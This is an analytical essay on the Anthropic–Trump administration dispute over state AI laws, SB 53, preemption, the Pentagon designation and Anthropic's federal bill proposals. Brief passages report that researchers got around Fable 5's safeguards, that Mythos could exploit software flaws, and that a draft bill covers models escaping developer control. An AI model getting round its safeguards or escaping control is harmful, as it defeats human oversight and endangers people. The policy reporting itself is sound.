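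In an October 15 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) argued that a frustration building for months had intensified. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting the company, writing that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointing out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He blamed Anthropic, saying its strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). In a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) reposted, he accused the company of supporting "the Left's vision of AI regulation".

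Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, widened the argument to groups that campaign on AI safety. Sharing one of Sacks's posts, he wrote that this lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. Nolan reported that he also accused it of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Krishnan asked why most people who forecast AI progress got their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large charity that supports AI safety work. He also asked how often safety groups talked to people who used AI at home or at work. He wrote that it was hard to trust policy work with an ideology behind it.

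Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who disliked Sacks's post, still agreed that parts of the AI safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of danger, and that forecasters had not always drawn on enough kinds of expertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes both sides at length in *AI #138 Part 2*.

On October 20 Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to Musk's xAI. Hoffman acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk replied, "Indeed." Sacks then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda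 to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Amodei published his statement the next day, without naming Sacks. It opened and closed by agreeing with Vice President Vance, who had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the aim should be more of the good and less of the bad. Amodei answered the accusations about politics and bias, defended SB 53, and repeated that he preferred one federal standard. He said Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of startups, so damaging them would make "no sense for us". Axios described the post as damage control but thought the company had kept to its earlier positions.

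### Would the rules hurt smaller rivals?

Amodei's point about startups covers only part of the charge. Sacks's "startup ecosystem" includes both companies that build software on Claude and companies that train competing models. Anthropic loses money if regulation puts its customers out of business, but it could gain if regulation slows down its rivals.

SB 53 itself has very little effect on either kind of startup. The capture argument is stronger for a rival like the $600 million company in the example, which has the same duties as a company with more than ten times its revenue. But such a rival has already paid for one of the largest training runs in the world, so hiring a few more safety staff is unlikely to ruin it.

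The law could also reach more companies later. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) pointed out that more models may cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The state must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The legislature also wrote into the law that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass more legislation. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), Anthropic asked for rules that regulators could update and for more detail about companies' tests, and warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. A startup founder could reasonably worry about future rules, though only the legislature can change the definitions, and Anthropic's support for the revenue exemption suggests that it was not trying to bring small companies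 in.

Sacks made a better argument on his podcast, *All-In*, than he did on X. In an October episode, he said SB 53 wasn't bad by itself, MeriTalk reported. He worried that every state would write its own version, with different reports and deadlines. Europe, he argued, had at least tried to agree on one authority. "We're gonna have 50," he said. "They're gonna have one." In December he told Bloomberg TV that such a system would be hard for "small companies and startups, especially innovators", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Even if every state exempted small companies, a startup might still have to pay a lawyer to check whether it qualified in each state.

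This is a serious objection to a patchwork, which Anthropic also opposes. SB 53 limits the problem a little by overriding newer city and county rules on the same subject, giving way where federal law preempts it, and allowing the state to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own. The two sides really disagree about whether states should wait for Congress, as they did in the moratorium fight.

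### What the law cost Anthropic

Critics have a stronger case when they say that SB 53 placed little new burden on Anthropic. The company wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published a policy on managing the risks of more capable models and long reports on the models it released. However, Anthropic can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and it must publish its reasons if it changes the framework.

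Anthropic also openly gave a commercial reason for wanting the law. If disclosure is voluntary, a lab can save time and money by disclosing less, and its competitors may feel pressure to do the same. Anthropic wanted "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", which protects a careful company from less careful competitors. Its support for such a rule is self-interested, but the rule mainly constrains large labs that have been secretive, not startups.

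If SB 53 had favored big AI companies, more of them would probably have wanted it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both tech industry groups, opposed the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended, though some of them may not have had time to respond to the last changes. Anthropic could have seen an advantage in already doing much of what the law required, but it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were too. If so, the law would have given it little advantage over its main competitors.

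### Who was responsible for the state bills?

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state legislation is the weakest part of Sacks's post. States had proposed nearly 1,000 AI bills by the summer of 2025, and few of the laws at stake in the moratorium fight concerned catastrophic risks. Two other California bills from that session, on chatbots and children, didn't concern those risks either; Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, before the federal fight began.

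Even SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, not Anthropic. That fits Krishnan's complaint about the AI safety lobby better than Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AI safety rules, could remember no other state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright. In 2024 the company pushed for a weaker SB 1047 and still declined to endorse the result. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would oppose the vast majority of state AI bills if asked. That is a guess, but it fits the company's actions better than Sacks's version does.

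Anthropic did help keep states free to pass such laws by lobbying against the moratorium. That lobbying is the company's only real connection to the "woke AI" that Sacks said it wanted to bring in through blue states. On *All-In*, he explained that he was thinking of Colorado. The only way he could see to comply with its law was for developers to build in "a new DEI layer" that stops a model from giving answers with unequal effects on protected groups. SB 53, by contrast, contains nothing about discrimination. The moratorium would have blocked Colorado's law, so everyone who opposed the moratorium, including seventeen Republican governors, helped that law survive.

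### Sincerity and the counter-charge

Many of Clark's defenders argued that he meant what he wrote. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it "obvious" that Anthropic's people were sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought nobody would publish an essay that sounded so strange to ordinary readers without believing it. Albergotti (2025), who had spent years judging corporate spin, also concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Their record supports this, since they were writing about that burning boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed and had competitors to hold back.

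Sincerity is a good answer to the charge of "fear-mongering", which suggests that Anthropic exaggerates its fears for gain, but it doesn't answer the rest of Sacks's accusation. A company can honestly believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors, and its honesty does not reduce a startup's legal costs. Albergotti quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem while it continued to build AI. 404 Media similarly argued that warnings about AI's power can make the companies that build it look more valuable. Sacks's case therefore depends on what the rules do, and SB 53 does little of what he described.

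Sacks's critics made the same accusation against him and others in the administration. Krishnan, like Sacks, came from venture capital, having been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI startups. Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that a handful of associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Scale held "every key AI position" in the government, and were now lecturing everyone else about regulatory capture. "Every" was an exaggeration. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* called Sacks an active beneficiary of capture and noted that the administration had awarded contracts to Palantir, which Thiel co-founded. Having people from an industry write its policy is closer to the strict meaning of regulatory capture than a company endorsing a disclosure law.

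At the end of November the *New York Times* published a report on Sacks's business conflicts, and his friends in the industry defended him. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, praised him as one of the capable private citizens who "selflessly volunteered for government service". Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, called the report "almost strategic sabotage", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts*. These answers are about character and have the same weakness as the defense of Clark's sincerity. Even if Sacks honestly believes that light regulation is good for the country, investors in AI companies would still profit from it.

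Sacks's better defense is his long-standing argument that a single light standard would help every startup, including those in which he and his friends have no stake. That could be true even if he gained from it personally, just as disclosure could be good policy even though it suits Anthropic. Sacks has not allowed for that possibility in Anthropic's case. He was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

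## How the dispute continued after October 2025

Six weeks after his October statement, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. On December 4, 2025, he met Trump administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators to discuss AI policy and export controls (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). A company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" and stressed that Anthropic and Trump both wanted America and its democratic allies to win the AI race. The disagreement over chips remained. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also met Trump and Republican lawmakers that week, and told reporters that sales restrictions had not slowed China down. The disagreement over state laws got worse a week later.

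### The December 2025 order on state laws

Sacks and a coalition of technology companies had first tried Congress again, seeking to include preemption of state AI laws in the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Trump backed them, writing in a post that some states wanted to "embed DEI ideology into AI models" and giving a Black George Washington as an example, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). The example was poor, because Google's Gemini had drawn such pictures without any state law requiring it. Republicans split over the provision, and on December 2 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

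Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Sacks championed it, and OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had led months of lobbying for action against state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. The text in the Federal Register (2025) gives Sacks's office a part in nearly every step:

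- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on the list lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Cruz had tried a similar condition in the Senate that summer. Other agencies must consider attaching such conditions to their own grants.
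- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- Sacks and Kratsios must draft a bill for Congress. It may not override state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI.

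The instruction to the Federal Trade Commission turns the "woke AI" complaint into a legal theory. Suppose a lender's model scores two groups of applicants differently, and a state law against discrimination makes the developer adjust the scores. Under the theory, if the original scores were accurate, the adjusted ones deceive the people who rely on them, which federal law already forbids. The order names Colorado's law as an example. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) called this a notable reversal, because the commission had previously warned companies that biased algorithms could get them into legal trouble. The theory depends on the original scores being accurate, which the parties to a discrimination case often dispute.

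SB 53 requires nothing of that kind, but the order could cover it on other grounds. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and ZwillGen expected transparency requirements to be among the targets.

At the signing, Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone but "push back on the most onerous examples of state regulations", as quoted in Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy Overriding States*. Trump said AI developers needed "a central source of approval", according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). Sacks, however, later campaigned against any approval process.

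The order cannot cancel state AI laws, which remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, according to ZwillGen. It can still make them expensive to pass. In spring 2026, officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee in person to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills, Platformer reported. Anthropic also wanted a single federal standard, but it wanted that standard in place before state laws were overridden. In June 2026 it began taking its own proposals for a federal standard to lawmakers.

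### The Pentagon dispute

The most damaging conflict of 2026 began over a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued in a blog post that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*.

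Talks failed on February 27, 2026. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Hours later OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth also wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which Axios said went several steps beyond what a designation requires. The ban would cover companies such as Nvidia, which sells to the military and also supplies chips that Anthropic cannot operate without.

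Most of this was a new dispute over whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its product, which has little to do with startups, SB 53 or Claude's opinions. The government had a reasonable case for not buying from Anthropic. Commanders don't want to find out during an operation that a supplier objects, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Trump made roughly this argument in a post quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The argument is weaker as a case for the designation, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else instead, as it did that evening.

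Axios reported that defense officials were furious about Amodei's blog post because they thought he was trying to "virtue signal" to his own employees and to engineers at rival companies. They felt that if he only wanted to walk away, he should have done it quietly. Their reaction continued the 2025 quarrel, in which White House officials had resented Anthropic's public opposition to the moratorium in much the same way.

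Sacks made the connection himself two days later, in response to a 2024 interview in which Marc Andreessen said that Biden officials had planned to limit AI to two or three big companies under government control and protect them from competition. "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work," Sacks wrote, and named Anthropic. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

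This combined the complaint about Democrats with the one about regulatory capture. Anthropic had hired former Biden officials. As early as May 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* named Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra as former Biden officials on the staff and Ben Buchanan as an adviser. It also named two policy employees who had worked for Republicans, Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. This supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic hired from both parties, though their jobs, as a legislative analyst and a lobbyist, sound more junior. The rest of Sacks's argument depends on Andreessen's recollection of private meetings, and Sacks did not show that the people Anthropic hired had said any such thing.

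Anthropic pledged to challenge the designation in court, Axios reported. Several lawsuits followed, and in May 2026 the administration was still defending its decision, according to Platformer.

Sacks had denied in October 2025 that the administration was targeting Anthropic. Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor made that denial much harder to maintain.

### The administration's change of view on AI risk

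While some officials worked to remove Anthropic's models from the government, others tried to get agencies more of them because of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the government considered it a national security risk. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies. The White House opposed its plan to expand the preview to 120, while the National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer.

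By early May 2026 the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, an idea close to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The reviews would be done by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden until the Trump administration renamed it less than a year earlier. The commerce secretary's statement on the renaming referred to regulation "under the guise of national security". Trump then signed an executive order that gave security officials a larger role in examining models before release.

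The government used its new persuasive powers on Anthropic first. On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest widely available model. Within hours, the administration imposed export restrictions on Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that this was the first known time the government had in effect told a leading AI company that its models were not safe for the public.

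This time Anthropic argued that the danger was exaggerated, because other models, including ones anyone can download, could do what had alarmed Amazon's researchers. According to Ramkumar, many security experts who had seen the findings agreed and thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers said in an open letter that the action had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. The restriction was temporary. Ramkumar said many people were asking whether it was about all leading models or Anthropic in particular, which was a fair question after the months of fighting beforehand.

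The change of view weakens the charge of fear-mongering, because officials who had dismissed such warnings a year earlier acted on them after seeing what a model could do. Neither this change nor Clark's sincerity rebuts the charge of regulatory capture. The change was also inconsistent. In September Trump was again saying that AI needed no regulation, and Noah (2026) complained about this in the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*.

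### Sacks's arguments in 2026

Sacks left the czar post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He still advised the president and kept his podcast, but he was no longer running AI policy day to day when the administration began to consider reviewing models.

In July Sacks took up open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. Many of the best come from China, and critics alleged that the Chinese developers had stolen American intellectual property. Sacks argued on *All-In* that labeling these models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines had both further trained a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on their own data. Once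 a company runs the model on its own computers, he said, no data goes back to China, and it is "not a Chinese model anymore". In his view, Anthropic did not want the competition.

This is a better argument about competition than the one he had made about SB 53. A free model that is nearly as good as Claude limits what Anthropic can charge, so Anthropic has an interest in rules that restrict it. Safety rules can also be harder on developers of open models for technical reasons. If a tester finds a flaw in a closed model, its maker can add a safeguard the next day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is also the main safety argument for treating open models differently, so it may be hard to tell a rule that protects the public from one that protects Anthropic's prices.

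In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Amodei wrote a long reply on X about regulation, which Fortune summarized. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, mostly by exempting companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. Open models solve only part of that problem, he said, since someone still has to pay to run them. He wanted rules that allowed open models but addressed their particular risks.

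Amodei also rejected Baker's complaint that his warnings had turned the public against AI. He thought people distrusted the industry because it had not kept promises such as curing diseases, and called that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, "including Anthropic". His reply on regulation was more specific than his October 2025 reply because it covered competing developers as well as customers.

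Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already has some AI laws that are stricter than those in the United States. The restaurant comparison is imperfect because restaurants do not need approval for each new dish. Under the system Sacks described, AI companies, which may release several models a year, would need approval for each one.

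Amodei sharpened the debate in September by arguing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees', having industry and democratic governments cooperate to control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping the limits on chip exports. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Anthropic was no longer the only leading company whose chief executive was sympathetic to such policies.

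Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told the two companies they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, and Sacks said the companies wanted that law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

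In 2025 Sacks had mostly said what he opposed, but he now proposed relying on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm a defective product causes. Unlike approval, liability applies after a release, so it creates no queue and needs no agency that an industry could capture. Sacks also objected that approval would supersede liability, letting a company avoid lawsuits by pointing to its permit. Constantin noted that the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so injured people will not have to prove the maker was careless.

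Liability works well for ordinary defects but less well for the disasters Amodei worries about, because these could cause more damage than any company can pay for, and the first case would come too late for the victims. Sacks's position is consistent if one thinks such disasters very unlikely, but in June his colleagues in government had acted as if they were more likely than that.

Suspicion of regulatory capture had meanwhile spread well beyond the White House. Noah, writing from the left, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure was dangerous. But a slower race benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

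### Anthropic's proposals and the state of preemption

By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more regulation than it had in 2025. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". SB 53 is therefore a less useful guide to what the company wants, and Sacks's warning about an approval process is more relevant than when he first accused Anthropic.

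On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules, such as twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

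In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

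This time the harshest critics were people who wanted strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made stopping a dangerous model even harder. The June shutdown shows why that would appeal to Anthropic, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards might not have counted as an imminent risk on that scale. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making openly since June, but promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

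The episode is evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic wants the strictest rules it can get, but it is consistent with the more ordinary suspicion that the company prefers rules it finds acceptable. Hashim, who has no sympathy for Sacks's policies on safety, also concluded that business interests had won.

On November 30 Amodei published a stricter outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He said Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for safety, and had begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. He also praised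 the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, and noted that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his first one. On that point the administration had moved closer to Amodei than to Sacks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, described a cold reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

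By early December 2026, no federal law had replaced state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to preempt them since the December 2025 order, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Such a standard would probably be closer to Amodei's position than to Sacks's, but Trump would still have to sign it.
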